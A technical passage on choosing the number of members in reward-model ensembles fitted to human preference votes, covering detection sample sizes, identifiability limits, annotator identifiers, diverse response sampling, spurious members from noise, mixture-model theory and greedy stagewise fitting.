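The noise floor is the same for every ensemble, so the ensemble with the lowest expected measured error is still the best one. For the same reason, a developer who tests two ensemble sizes on the same held-out pairs can measure the difference between their errors much more precisely than either error alone.

Take the best two-member ensemble in the example and the perfect three-member one. On each pair, subtract the second's squared error from the first's. The term $e^2$ appears in both and cancels, which leaves

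$$D = d^2 - 2\,d\,e,$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two ensembles' vote fractions. It is 0.05 on type 1, −0.05 on type 2, 0.1 on type 3 and 0 on type 4. The average of $D$ is the familiar 0.00375. With four votes per pair its standard deviation is 0.023, so the standard error over $N$ pairs is $0.023/\sqrt N$. The average difference reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, at about 150 pairs. If the developer tested each size on its own set of pairs, the $e^2$ terms would not cancel, and each set would need about 2,300.

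A test with 150 pairs would still miss the third member about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. About 300 pairs give an 80% chance of passing the threshold. Both figures assume that the developer knows the members exactly. Fitted members have errors. If those errors halve the gain from the third member without changing the spread of $D$, the required number of pairs quadruples. Pairs that share a prompt also provide less information than the same number of unrelated pairs.

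The calculation extends to other groups. Suppose a group with share $w$ is alone in its preference on a fraction $f$ of pairs, and everyone agrees on the rest. With four votes per pair, the difference between leaving the group out and including it reaches two standard errors at roughly

$$N \approx \frac{4}{w f}$$

held-out pairs. Those pairs contain about 16 votes from the group's members that go against everyone else, whatever $w$ and $f$ are. A 10% group that dissents on a quarter of pairs needs about 160 pairs, and one that dissents on 5% of pairs needs 800. For a 1% group that dissents on 5% of pairs, the number is 8,000, which is nearly as many pairs as the whole of MultiPref has. The small errors discussed in the last section are therefore often detectable, but only by someone who has set aside enough pairs and compares the sizes directly.

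### More votes per pair or more pairs

For the comparison between two and three members, the number of annotation votes needed hardly depends on how they are spread across pairs. Reaching two standard errors takes 580 pairs with one vote each, 148 with four, or 62 with ten, which is about 600 votes in every case. More votes per pair lower the noise floor, but the same number of votes then covers fewer pairs.

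Fitting is a different task, and for it, labelling more prompts may work better than collecting more labels per prompt. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two language models to predict the share of people who prefer one response to another. They used 50,000 labels in total, spread over either 5,000 prompts with ten labels each or 50,000 prompts with one each. The mean squared error was 0.076 on one model and 0.089 on the other with 50,000 prompts, compared with 0.097 and 0.114 with 5,000.

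Li and colleagues used supervised training on the deep dataset and reinforcement learning on the broad one, so the difference in results may not come from the data alone. The figures for the broad dataset come from training with a reward based on the squared distance between the prediction and the vote. With a logarithmic reward, the second model's error was 0.119, slightly worse than with the deep data. The labels also came from a language model playing randomly chosen personas, since most existing datasets have too few raters per item for such a test.

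Estimating the noise floor requires at least two votes per pair. With only one, the developer can tell which of two ensembles is better but not how far the better one is from perfect. A reasonable compromise is to collect one vote per pair for most of the fitting data and several per pair for a smaller held-out set.

### Different populations with identical votes

Even with enough votes to eliminate the noise, the number of groups can remain ambiguous, because populations with different numbers of groups can produce the same vote fractions.

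A developer with a billion anonymous votes could not tell whether the example population has three groups, four or eight, because all three can produce the same vote fractions. The four nested members from the first section, where everyone who dissents on a less divisive type also dissents on the more divisive ones, match the fractions as well as the three real groups do. So does a population in which 40%, 30% and 10% of people dissent on types 1, 2 and 3, with dissent on each type independent of dissent on the others. That population has eight kinds of people, and the largest, at 38%, always sides with the majority.

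An ensemble with two members can't match these fractions, because two weights that sum to one give at most two values strictly between 0 and 1, and the data contain three. Anonymous votes can therefore show that an ensemble is too small to match them, but they can't show that its size equals the number of groups.

The difficulty gets worse when people waver. If 60% of votes favor the first response, everyone may choose it with probability 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 in its favor. Or there may be two groups, with 70% of people choosing it with probability 0.857 and the other 30% with probability 0.001. The smaller group's preference is so strong that the average score gap is then −0.82, in favor of the second response. We can't tell the two cases apart from the votes on this pair.

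Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove the general result that no method can learn how responses rank by average reward across user types without information about annotators. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that for any algorithm, the population's average reward can be arbitrarily far from the algorithm's answer, even with only two annotators and perfectly representative data.

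Shirali and colleagues also prove a result that bears more directly on the number of groups. No M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance of the score gap across types of user from anonymous votes. This variance is zero if everyone has the same gap and positive if they differ. An M-estimator is any method that picks its parameters by minimizing an average loss over the data, which covers most practical methods. An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow.

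These theorems rule out a method that works for every population, but some populations are easier. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, votes on several responses to the same prompt can reveal a mixture of groups. A single group that prefers response 1 to 2 with probability 0.6, and 2 to 3 with probability 0.6, must prefer 1 to 3 with probability 0.69. If the fraction of votes for 1 over 3 is 0.6 instead, either there is more than one group or the model is wrong. Procaccia and colleagues note that earlier work gets positive results for mixtures when there are enough alternatives to compare. However, preference datasets usually offer at most four responses per prompt, and a developer would have to trust the Bradley–Terry model before interpreting small departures from it as evidence of extra groups.

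Pairwise votes also don't show what people would choose from a longer list. Every pair splits 50/50 if half of the population ranks three responses 1, 2, 3 and the other half ranks them 3, 2, 1, but also if all six possible rankings are equally common. Response 2 is nobody's favorite in the first case and the favorite of a third of the population in the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking for rankings or for the best of several responses. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), Chidambaram and colleagues make a related argument that binary comparisons can be insufficient when people differ in unobserved ways, and they propose ternary feedback. An and Du list which kinds of feedback would be enough as an open problem.

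### What annotator identifiers add

Knowing which votes came from the same person can help distinguish people who waver from people who consistently disagree with each other. Suppose each person judges the 0.6 pair twice, and their two answers are independent apart from their lasting preferences. If everyone chooses the first response with probability 0.6, then 36% choose it both times. If 60% of people always choose it and 40% always choose the other, then 60% choose it both times.

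Shirali and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let $J_1$ be the probability that a random person picks the first response both times, and $J_2$ the probability that they pick the first response and then the second. The variance of the score gap is approximately

$$\frac{J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\Delta \bar r)^2}.$$

The sum $J_1 + J_2$ is the vote fraction, and the denominator converts a variance in probabilities to one in scores, using the slope of the logistic function at the average gap $\Delta \bar r$. The numerator is 0 if everyone is equally unsure and 0.24 if everyone is sure. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, since the method trains a model on any two comparisons by the same person and then applies it with the same comparison in both positions. That step relies heavily on the model's ability to generalize. Shirali and colleagues use the variance to correct the training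 of a single language model, not to count groups, but their method shows that the only extra information the theorems require is two linked votes per person.

Linked votes also distinguish populations that look the same in anonymous votes. The table gives the share of people who vote against the majority on both of two pair types.

| Dissent on both | Groups A, B and C | Four nested members | Unconnected dissent |
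|---|---|---|---|
| Types 1 and 2 | 30% | 30% | 12% |
| Types 1 and 3 | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Types 2 and 3 | 0% | 10% | 3% |

In the real population, nobody dissents on both type 2 and type 3. If the nested description were true, a tenth of people would, and a sample of 29 people who had each voted on one pair of each type would have a 95% chance of including at least one such person. If dissent on the two types were unconnected, the sample would need 99 people for the same chance. This test doesn't require assigning anyone to a group, because it combines a few votes from each of many people.

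To fit a separate reward function to each group, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, a developer needs to know which group each person belongs to. Group A is six times as large as group C, so the odds that a person belongs to C rather than A start at 1 to 6. The two groups disagree on types 1 and 3, which make up half of all pairs, so only votes on those types are informative. If people follow their group's ordering 80% of the time, each informative vote multiplies the odds by 4 when it matches C's ordering and divides them by 4 when it matches A's. For a member of C, the odds therefore grow by an average factor of about $4^{0.8-0.2} = 4^{0.6} = 2.3$ per informative vote. Reaching odds of 19 to 1, or 95% probability, takes about 5.7 informative votes, or about 12 comparisons in total.

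That is an average, and individual cases vary. If six of the twelve comparisons are informative, at least five have to match C's ordering for the odds to exceed 19 to 1, which happens for 66% of C's members. With 20 comparisons, ten of them informative, the odds exceed 19 to 1 for 88% of members. Groups that rarely disagree require many more comparisons. If A and C differed on only 5% of pairs, it would take about 114 comparisons per person.

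By this standard, some existing datasets have enough votes per person for groups that often disagree, but not for groups that rarely do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Each Community Alignment comparison is a choice among four responses, so it yields three pairs, but these pairs are not independent evidence.

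### When the responses are too alike

Identifiers don't help if people never compare responses they disagree about. If the example's dataset contained only pairs of types 1 and 4, the members of B and C would vote identically, and even perfect data would reveal only two groups.

Zhang and colleagues found that this is a serious problem in practice. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday chatbot prompts. One response was a language model's default answer, and the researchers selected the other three so that two represented opposite values and one was balanced. Most prompts concerned one of two dimensions that explained much of the global variation in values in earlier research: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

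People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and scored the answers on the same two dimensions. Almost all of the models' English answers were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring models on both dimensions, so most people's preferences were outside the models' range.

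Researchers usually collect preference data by drawing several responses from a model independently and asking people to choose among them. Across the 21 models, a set of four such responses included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one with survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each word more random, did not reliably increase these rates. Asking a model to write four responses together and make them represent diverse values raised the rates to 60% and 53%, although the instruction didn't mention any particular values. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because the presence of one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

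The new method can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a tenth of people prefer the traditional response whenever there is one, everyone else prefers the alternative, and no set of four responses contains more than one traditional response. When a set contains one, half of its pairs include it, so the group disagrees with the majority on 7.5% of pairs under ordinary sampling and 30% under the new method. By the rule above, detecting the group then takes about 130 held-out pairs instead of 530.

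Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on learning with the prompts from PRISM. A GPT-4o judge picked whichever response better matched a chosen value, and they used its choices to fine-tune two language models with four standard methods. When the responses were sampled independently, the fine-tuned models matched that value better than the models before fine-tuning only about as often as chance, even with PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models. When one model had written the responses as a diverse set, the win rates were around 70% to 90%. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment tests whether a known preference can be learned from the responses, not whether a method would discover an unknown group.

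They then built Community Alignment with this kind of sampling. It has 233,319 comparisons, about two thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. For the first prompt in each conversation, three of the four responses come from a diverse set and the fourth is a model's default answer. At least 10 people responded to each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM has one annotator per prompt. Because the dataset combines linked votes with repeated votes on the same responses, it is unusually suitable for comparing ensemble sizes.

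Even so, there may be no groups to find. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from fitting individual preferences on this dataset. In the survey, people's scores on the two value dimensions formed a single hump around the balanced position, not separate clusters. Averaging each person's choices over a limited number of prompts could have blurred some clusters. But if tastes vary continuously, there is no true number of groups, and *k* only determines how finely the ensemble divides the range.

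Calibration error is defined as an average over pairs that the model ordinarily produces, but a deliberately varied set contains more contested pairs. An extra ensemble member that clearly improves calibration on the varied set may therefore make little difference to the answers users normally see. A developer can use the varied pairs to find which groups exist, then measure calibration error on ordinary pairs.

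## The upper limit on size, and what goes wrong above it

Three members fit the example population perfectly, but a developer who doesn't know that could easily train five or ten. The developer couldn't detect the excess from the error on the fitting data, because extra members only give the fit more freedom. The surplus members must still rank one response above the other in every pair, and what they learn depends on whatever the real groups don't explain.

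### Copies and accidental splits

The least harmful result of having too many members is that one duplicates another. If two members both follow group A's ordering, the calibration error stays at zero as long as their weights add up to 0.6. The weights could be 0.35 and 0.25, or 0.59 and 0.01, and collecting more votes would not favor either split. The developer pays to train and store an additional language model for no benefit. Anyone who reads the weights as group sizes would also get the wrong idea. With weights of 0.35 and 0.25, A's two members look like two groups, each about the size of B, whose weight is 0.3, although A has twice as many people as B.

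An accidental split is harder to recognize, because the two halves differ in their recorded votes. Suppose each of group A's 600 people judges five type 1 pairs and prefers the first response with probability 0.8 on each. By chance, about 26% of them, or 158 people, choose the second response at least twice. A clustering method with one cluster too many can put these people in a group of their own. Their recorded votes favor the second response 45% of the time, compared with 11% for the rest of A. On new pairs, both halves would choose it 20% of the time.

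The new member represents preferences that nobody has. It is also based on 3,160 votes, while A's original member had 12,000. With anonymous votes, a surplus member can make the same mistake with pairs instead of people, by learning which type 1 pairs happened to get four votes out of four.

### Votes from people who weren't paying attention

If 5% of the people in each group click at random, the vote fractions on the four pair types become 0.595, 0.69, 0.88 and 0.975. A, B and C all prefer the first response on type 4, so no mixture of them can produce 0.975, and an exact fit needs a member that prefers the second. The simplest solution gives A, B and C weights of 0.595, 0.285 and 0.095, and gives the remaining 0.025 to a member that prefers the second response on every type. If the type 4 pairs are those where one response is plainly better, this member prefers the worse response on all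 of them.

Testing on held-out pairs doesn't reveal the problem, because the careless people voted on those pairs too. With four votes per pair, the improvement from adding the fourth member reaches two standard errors at about 1,250 held-out pairs. Four members do predict the votes better than three, but nobody in the population has the fourth member's ordering.

At higher error rates, the spurious member can outweigh real groups. If annotators record 20% of all votes backwards, the best-fitting ensemble gives it a weight of 0.2, more than B's 0.18 and over three times C's 0.06. That error rate may be plausible. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that 20% to 40% of preference pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent, although "inconsistent" could include honest disagreement. Honest hesitation has the same effect as recording errors. If everyone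 prefers the first response with probability 0.8, a calibrated ensemble needs members with a total weight of 0.2 that prefer the second.

Pairwise calibration treats every split vote as disagreement to reproduce. RE-PO is built on the opposite assumption, that each pair has a single noise-free preference and that votes against it are errors. Every annotator has a reliability $\eta$, which is the probability that one of their votes matches the noise-free preference. The method starts from a guess at each reliability and alternates between two steps. In the first, it computes the probability that each vote is correct:

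$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Here $p$ is the language model's current probability that the noise-free preference agrees with the vote. In the second step, the method sets each annotator's reliability to the average of $w$ over their votes and trains the language model with each vote weighted by its $w$. The remaining weight, $1-w$, goes to the opposite preference, so a vote with $w$ close to 0 counts as a vote for the other response.

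Suppose training has settled firmly on A's ordering in the original example population. Members of A then have a reliability of 1. Members of C agree with A only on types 2 and 4, and members of B only on types 3 and 4, so both groups have a reliability of 0.5, the same as someone who clicks at random. Group C casts 1,000 votes against A's ordering, and the method would reverse nearly all of them.

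Cao and colleagues applied RE-PO to MultiPref, one of the datasets on which Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles. The method assigned most of the 227 annotators reliabilities near 1, but gave some much lower values. Some annotators still got low values when the researchers changed the starting reliability from 0.80 to 0.99 and when they switched between two language models. The researchers interpret these annotators as noisy. Down-weighting them improved the trained models. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for one model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for the other.

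Those gains don't show that the annotators in the tail were careless, because a judge with mainstream tastes would also reward a model for ignoring unusual tastes. Cao and colleagues tested their estimates by adding random errors to copies of a dataset, and the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. But they used GPT-4o's labels as the truth, so the test contained no legitimate dissent. Their convergence theorem doesn't allow for it either, since it assumes a model that already matches the one true preference distribution. A low reliability means that an annotator often disagrees with the model. An ensemble fitted to MultiPref could add a member to represent the same annotators, but deciding whether it should would require checking whether their dissent follows a pattern.

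### Members with almost no data

An ensemble member can represent a real group and still be imprecise if that group cast too few votes. In the named form of the example's data, A's 600 people cast 12,000 votes and C's 100 people cast 2,000. Standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so C's are $\sqrt{6}$ (about 2.4) times as large as A's.

Having fewer votes harms a member's ordering more when the member has more to learn. Suppose each reward function is a weighted sum of 100 features of the response, and the true score gap on a pair is 0.41, which corresponds to a 60/40 preference. For small gaps, the variance of an estimated gap averages about $4d/N$, where $d$ is the number of features and $N$ the number of votes. The standard error is then 0.18 for A and 0.45 for C, so A's member puts the two responses in the wrong order about 1% of the time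 and C's member about 18% of the time. C is still much better off with its own member than with A's, which is right on only half of the pair types. A group of 2% would have 400 votes, and its member would be wrong about a third of the time by this approximation, which is optimistic when votes are so few.

Real reward functions have many more parameters. A common design takes the internal features of a pretrained language model and trains a linear head, a layer that converts them to a score. Llama-3-8B, the model that Halpern and colleagues used, has 4,096 such features. Given one vote on each of 2,000 different pairs, a linear head can normally reproduce any pattern of votes, even a random one. Developers limit this by penalizing large weights or stopping training early, but C's member depends heavily on those choices, much more than A's does.

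Halpern and colleagues prove a generalization bound that covers the ensemble as a whole. It limits how far the measured error on the fitting data, $\hat{\mathcal L}$, can be from the expected measured error on new pairs, $\mathcal L'$, which includes the noise floor. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every ensemble of $k$ members satisfies

$$\big|\mathcal L' - \hat{\mathcal L}\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2d'\log(eN/d')}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}, \qquad d' = 20\,(d+1)\,k\,\log\big(2(d+1)k\big).$$

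Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $d$ is the VC dimension of a single member, the largest number of pairs on which reward functions of that kind can produce every possible combination of preferences. For a linear head, $d$ is at most the number of features. The complexity term $d'$ comes from counting the ways an ensemble could rank the responses in $m$ pairs. A single member can rank them in roughly $m^d$ ways, so $k$ members with adjustable weights can rank them in roughly $m^{(d+1)k}$ ways. The ensemble can fit arbitrary noise only while this number exceeds $2^m$, the number of possible combinations of preferences, and it no longer does once $m$ is large compared with $(d+1)k$.

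For a linear head on 4,096 features, $d'$ is about 738,000 with one member, 2.5 million with three and 7.3 million with eight. The largest dataset Halpern and colleagues used has 263,256 pairs, labelled by models, and the largest human-labelled one has 21,000. With so few pairs, the logarithm in the bound is negative and the formula doesn't apply. Even with one member, the bound only drops below 1, the largest possible squared error, at about 4 million pairs. Guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.01 would take around 200 billion pairs. According to their training details, Halpern and colleagues updated all the model's parameters, not only the head, which would make $d$ far larger.

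The bound is this demanding because it covers every ensemble a developer could fit. Comparing two fitted ensembles on held-out pairs is much easier, so a few hundred pairs can be enough.

Under the bound, the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows slightly faster than $k$ times $d$, which favors smaller ensembles. The earlier guarantee that some ensemble of $k$ members has an error of at most $1/(4k)$ favors larger ones. If the estimation error grows like $\sqrt{k/N}$ and the approximation error shrinks like $1/k$, the best compromise has $k$ growing with the cube root of $N$, so doubling the ensemble takes eight times as many pairs. Both error rates are worst-case limits, so this gives a trend and cannot set $k$ for a particular dataset.

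### Surplus components in mixture models

Statisticians have studied a version of this problem in mixture models, where each observation comes from one of $K$ hidden groups and each component of the model is meant to represent one group. A mixture with more components than groups can describe the data perfectly in two ways. It can give a surplus component zero weight, so that the component's parameters can take any value. It can also make the surplus component a copy of a real one and split the real one's weight between them, which *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) describes.

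In 2011, Rousseau and Mengersen, in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, proved when each of these happens in a Bayesian analysis. Such an analysis starts with a prior, which assigns a plausibility to every setting of the parameters, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. They consider priors in which the plausibility of the weights $p_1, \dots, p_k$ is proportional to

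$$p_1^{\alpha_1 - 1} \cdots p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}.$$

A small $\alpha$ favors weights near zero. Let $d$ be the number of parameters in each component. If every $\alpha_j$ is below $d/2$, the total weight of the surplus components shrinks towards zero at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ observations. If every $\alpha_j$ is above $d/2$, at least two components become copies of each other, and neither one's weight shrinks to zero.

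The threshold comes from comparing the prior probability of emptying a surplus component with that of making it copy a real one. A surplus component is effectively empty if its weight is within about $n^{-1/2}$ of zero, which has a prior probability of about $n^{-\alpha/2}$. It copies a real component if all $d$ of its parameters are close to the real ones. They only need to be within about $n^{-1/4}$, because the errors in the two copies can be in opposite directions and mostly cancel out, so the prior probability of copying is about $n^{-d/4}$. Emptying is more probable when $\alpha/2 < d/4$, or $\alpha < d/2$.

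For a reward function with thousands of parameters, almost any ordinary prior satisfies this condition. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that surplus members will vanish in practice. It keeps $d$ fixed while the data grow without limit, whereas a linear head on 4,096 features has more parameters than the example has annotators. Neural networks also break some of the theorem's smoothness and identifiability conditions. Most developers also fit ensembles by minimizing a loss, without computing a posterior. Rousseau and Mengersen note that maximum likelihood, the closest statistical equivalent, has no comparably stable behavior when there are too many components.

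The rate is another difficulty. If each of the example's 1,000 annotators counts as one observation, $1/\sqrt n$ is about 0.03. A weight of 0.02 could then belong to a surplus member whose weight is shrinking toward zero or to a real group of 20 people. According to *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015), surplus groups become impossible to distinguish from real ones if their weights aren't close enough to zero. The choice of prior also has a noticeable effect in finite samples, according to *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018).

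All of this assumes that the component model is exactly right. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, show that when it is slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular number of components goes to zero as the data accumulate. Their result holds under mild conditions when no finite mixture of the chosen components reproduces the true distribution exactly, but mixtures with enough components come as close as one likes. With more data, the posterior has to get closer to the true distribution, and a mixture with a fixed number of components can only get so close. Eventually the remaining gap becomes detectable, and only adding a component can reduce it.

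Simulations fitted mixtures of Gaussian (bell-shaped) components to datasets of up to 10,000 observations. When the data came from two Gaussian groups, the posterior settled on two components. When the groups had a slightly sharper peak and heavier tails, the estimated number of components kept increasing with the size of the dataset. Contaminating Gaussian data with 1% of observations from another distribution caused the same increase. On gene-expression data from mouse brain cells, the method found the accepted number of cell types with 100 cells, but found more as the sample grew towards 3,008.

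Setting a maximum doesn't solve the problem, because the posterior then generally concentrates on that maximum, as Cai and colleagues prove. When they allowed between one and six components, the posterior concentrated on six for the non-Gaussian data. A developer who allows up to ten members and sees all ten used has therefore learned very little about the number of groups. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) describes such misspecification as frequent, and perhaps invariable, in practice.

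The theorem doesn't apply literally to votes on a fixed list of pairs, where the number of distinct vote patterns is finite. But reward ensembles have the same weakness, and tastes that vary continuously make it easy to see. Suppose people are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1, say from wanting the shortest answers to wanting the longest. Each pair has a threshold on the scale, also spread evenly, and everyone above it prefers the longer response. The best ensemble has $k$ equally weighted members placed at regular intervals, and its calibration error is $1/(12k^2)$. This never reaches zero, so another member always improves the fit, and whether the developer notices depends on the amount of held-out data:

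| Change in size | Reduction in calibration error | Held-out votes for a difference of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 0.0041 | 2,900 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.0010 | 17,500 |
| 10 to 11 | 0.00014 | 230,000 |

For larger ensembles, doubling the number of members takes about sixteen times as many votes. If a developer keeps adding members as long as the improvement is statistically detectable, the annotation budget mostly determines the ensemble's size. Halpern and colleagues also have a normative reason to stop early. They worry that very fine personalization reinforces biases and creates echo chambers, and they see a small ensemble as a middle way.

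### What a spurious member does to the trained model

The harm a surplus member causes depends on how the developer uses the ensemble. One such member, from the careless-annotator example, always prefers the second response and has a weight of 0.025.

When members are sampled by weight, the spurious member answers one request in forty. Those answers may be bad, but the other 97.5% are unaffected. A copy of A's member does no harm under this method, provided the two weights still add up to A's share. When users see one answer from each member, the spurious member's answer takes up a quarter of the space, and users see A's answer twice if A's member has a copy.

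If users pick their own ensemble member, a spurious member has no effect until someone chooses it. Automatic selection from a few votes is riskier. In the accidental split of group A, 26% of ordinary A users would vote for the second response in at least two of five type 1 pairs. A system that used those votes to select a member would assign these users the one fitted to chance variation, even though they have the same tastes as everyone else in A.

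The max-min objective, which always trains the model to raise the lowest member's score, can let the spurious member block all improvement. Suppose its scores are exactly the negatives of A's, and the developer centers every member's scores so that the starting model averages zero. If training changes A's average score to $a$, the spurious member's average becomes $-a$, so the lower of the two is never above zero. The starting model already achieves zero and has no penalty for drift, so it is the best policy under the objective, whatever A, B and C reward. The spurious member's weight of 0.025 makes no difference, because the objective doesn't use weights.

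A member fitted to random labels can cause trouble even if it isn't the opposite of another member. If its scores are nearly flat, its average stays near zero while the others rise, and it soon becomes the lowest. Every further update then goes toward raising a score that is only noise. A member fitted to too little data causes a milder version of this problem. If C is often the worst-served group, much of the training follows C's reward function, which is the least accurate of the three, and the model learns to produce responses that this function overrates. An exact copy of a member has no effect on max-min training, because it doesn't change which score is lowest.

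### Removing outliers, and the minorities that look like them

A developer who suspects a spurious member could remove it with the outlier rule of Halpern and colleagues, which is based on how often a member disagrees with random annotators. The rule's threshold is $\beta$ times the lowest achievable disagreement score, plus a margin of $(\beta+1)\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the ensemble's calibration error. For any $\beta$ of at least 2, their theorem limits the total weight of outliers to $1/(\beta-1)$. The earlier formula for how removing members affects calibration error then implies that a developer can obtain an ensemble with no outliers and a calibration error of at most $\big(\sqrt\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{\beta-1}\big)^2$ without collecting more votes.

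The proof compares every member with the function that disagrees least with the ensemble. That function's disagreement with the ensemble is the weighted average of its disagreements with the individual members, so members that disagree with it at least $\beta-1$ times as often as that average can hold at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the weight. The other members are too close to it to be outliers. The margin allows for the difference between the ensemble's vote fractions and the population's.

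The scores in the original example population show what the rule can and cannot separate:

| Member or voter | Disagreement score |
|---|---|
| Follows A | 0.20 |
| Follows B | 0.35 |
| Follows C | 0.45 |
| Clicks at random | 0.50 |
| Prefers the second response on types 1, 2 and 3 | 0.55 |
| Prefers the second response on every type | 0.80 |

With perfect calibration and $\beta = 3$, the threshold is 0.60. The rule then removes the spurious member that opposes everyone and keeps all three real groups, as a developer would want. With $\beta = 2$, as before, it also removes C. A group that consistently opposes the majority wherever people disagree has a higher score than the random clicker, so any threshold low enough to remove the clicker also removes that group.

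The guarantee is weak in the range where it matters. No score can exceed 1, so with a lowest score of 0.20 an outlier can exist only if $\beta$ is below 5. The theorem then allows outliers a total weight of more than 0.25, and its upper bound on the remaining error is above 0.0625. Following group A alone already achieves an error of 0.065. For populations that disagree more, the range of usable $\beta$ values is narrower. Imperfect calibration also raises the threshold for outliers. With $\beta = 2$ and a calibration error of 0.01, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.70.

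The pruning procedure in the proof can also remove members that are not outliers. It removes members in order of their disagreement with the ensemble, highest first, for as long as the total removed weight stays within $1/(\beta-1)$. On the correct three-member ensemble with $\beta = 3$, this limit is 0.5. The procedure removes C, with a weight of 0.1, and then B, with 0.3, and returns A alone, although none of the three is an outlier. The same proof supports a rule that removes only members whose disagreement with the ensemble is more than $\beta$ times the lowest possible. With $\beta = 3$, that rule keeps all three members.

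## Adding reward functions one at a time and deciding when to stop

A developer can look for the right ensemble size by adding reward functions one at a time and watching the ensemble's error on held-out pairs. Halpern and colleagues use a greedy method that statisticians call forward stagewise additive modeling, which trains each new reward function without changing the earlier ones. They consider it impractical to search over all *k* reward functions and their weights at once, because each function is a language model with billions of parameters.

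### The procedure

The data are pairs of responses, each with an observed vote fraction $\tilde p$.

1. Train the first reward function $r_1$ to minimize the average of $\big(\tilde p - \sigma(r_1(x,y_1) - r_1(x,y_2))\big)^2$, and give it a weight of 1.
2. For every training pair, compute the residual $\varepsilon = \tilde p - \hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the current ensemble's vote fraction.
3. Train a new reward function $r_j$ to minimize the average of $\big(\varepsilon - \sigma(r_j(x,y_1) - r_j(x,y_2))\big)^2$. It starts from the same fine-tuned language model as the others did.
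4. Keep all the reward functions fixed and choose new weights for all of them, so that the squared error on the training pairs is as small as possible.
5. Measure the error on held-out prompts. Return to step 2 unless the error has stopped falling or the ensemble has reached a size fixed in advance.

Step 1 needs the actual vote fractions. Many datasets record only the majority's choice, which turns a 3–1 split into a unanimous vote and leaves later members with nothing to learn from. Step 4 takes little compute because the error is a quadratic function of only *k* numbers.

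Step 3 fits the logistic function $\sigma$, which can't be negative, to a residual that can. This works if each pair is equally likely to appear in either order. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the residual and turns $\sigma$ into $1-\sigma$, so the fit is pulled towards $\varepsilon$ in one order and $1+\varepsilon$ in the other, and settles halfway, at $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$. The new member therefore gives the first response a higher reward than the second when the residual is positive, a lower one when it is negative, and the same reward when it is zero.

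Sorting each pair so that the majority's choice always comes first would break this method. Every residual after the first stage would be negative or zero, so the second member would learn to prefer the less popular response in every pair, even where everybody agreed.

### The procedure on the example population

Suppose that the example population supplies unlimited votes, and that a member with no preference on a pair type happens to rank the first response higher. The stages then go as follows:

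| Stage | Target on types 1 to 4 | New member prefers the second response on | Weights | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.90, 1.00 | no type | 1 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.50 | types 1, 2 and 3 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.0117 |
| 3 | 0.37, 0.47, 0.67, 0.50 | types 1 and 2 | 0.65, 0.10, 0.25 | 0.00125 |
| 4 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.50, 0.50 | type 1 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 |

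The greedy method does worse because it doesn't look ahead. Its two-member ensemble has three times the error of the best possible pair (0.00375), and it needs four members to reach zero error when the right three would do. The new weights help a lot, though. The second member crudely offsets the first, and its weight falls from 0.27 to 0.10 once better members are available.

The final ensemble is the four-member one from the first section, with no member for group C. At stage 4 the new member's target on type 3 is exactly 0.5, so the votes don't determine which response it should rank higher. If it had ranked the second response higher on that type, it would have had C's ordering. Step 4 would then have given A, B and C their true weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and reduced the second member's weight to zero. Whether the procedure finds the three real groups or four members, some of which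 match no group, therefore depends on how this tie is broken.

### What another member costs, and what it learns

Each new member takes one more fine-tuning run, so training time grows in proportion to the size of the ensemble. The runs can't happen in parallel, since each needs the residuals from the one before. But every ensemble contains all the smaller ones, so testing sizes 1 to 8 takes eight runs, compared with 36 if the developer trained each size from scratch. The developer also has to train the member that fails the test, so the search takes one more run than the final ensemble requires. If the developer then trains a separate language model for each accepted member, that adds another run per member.

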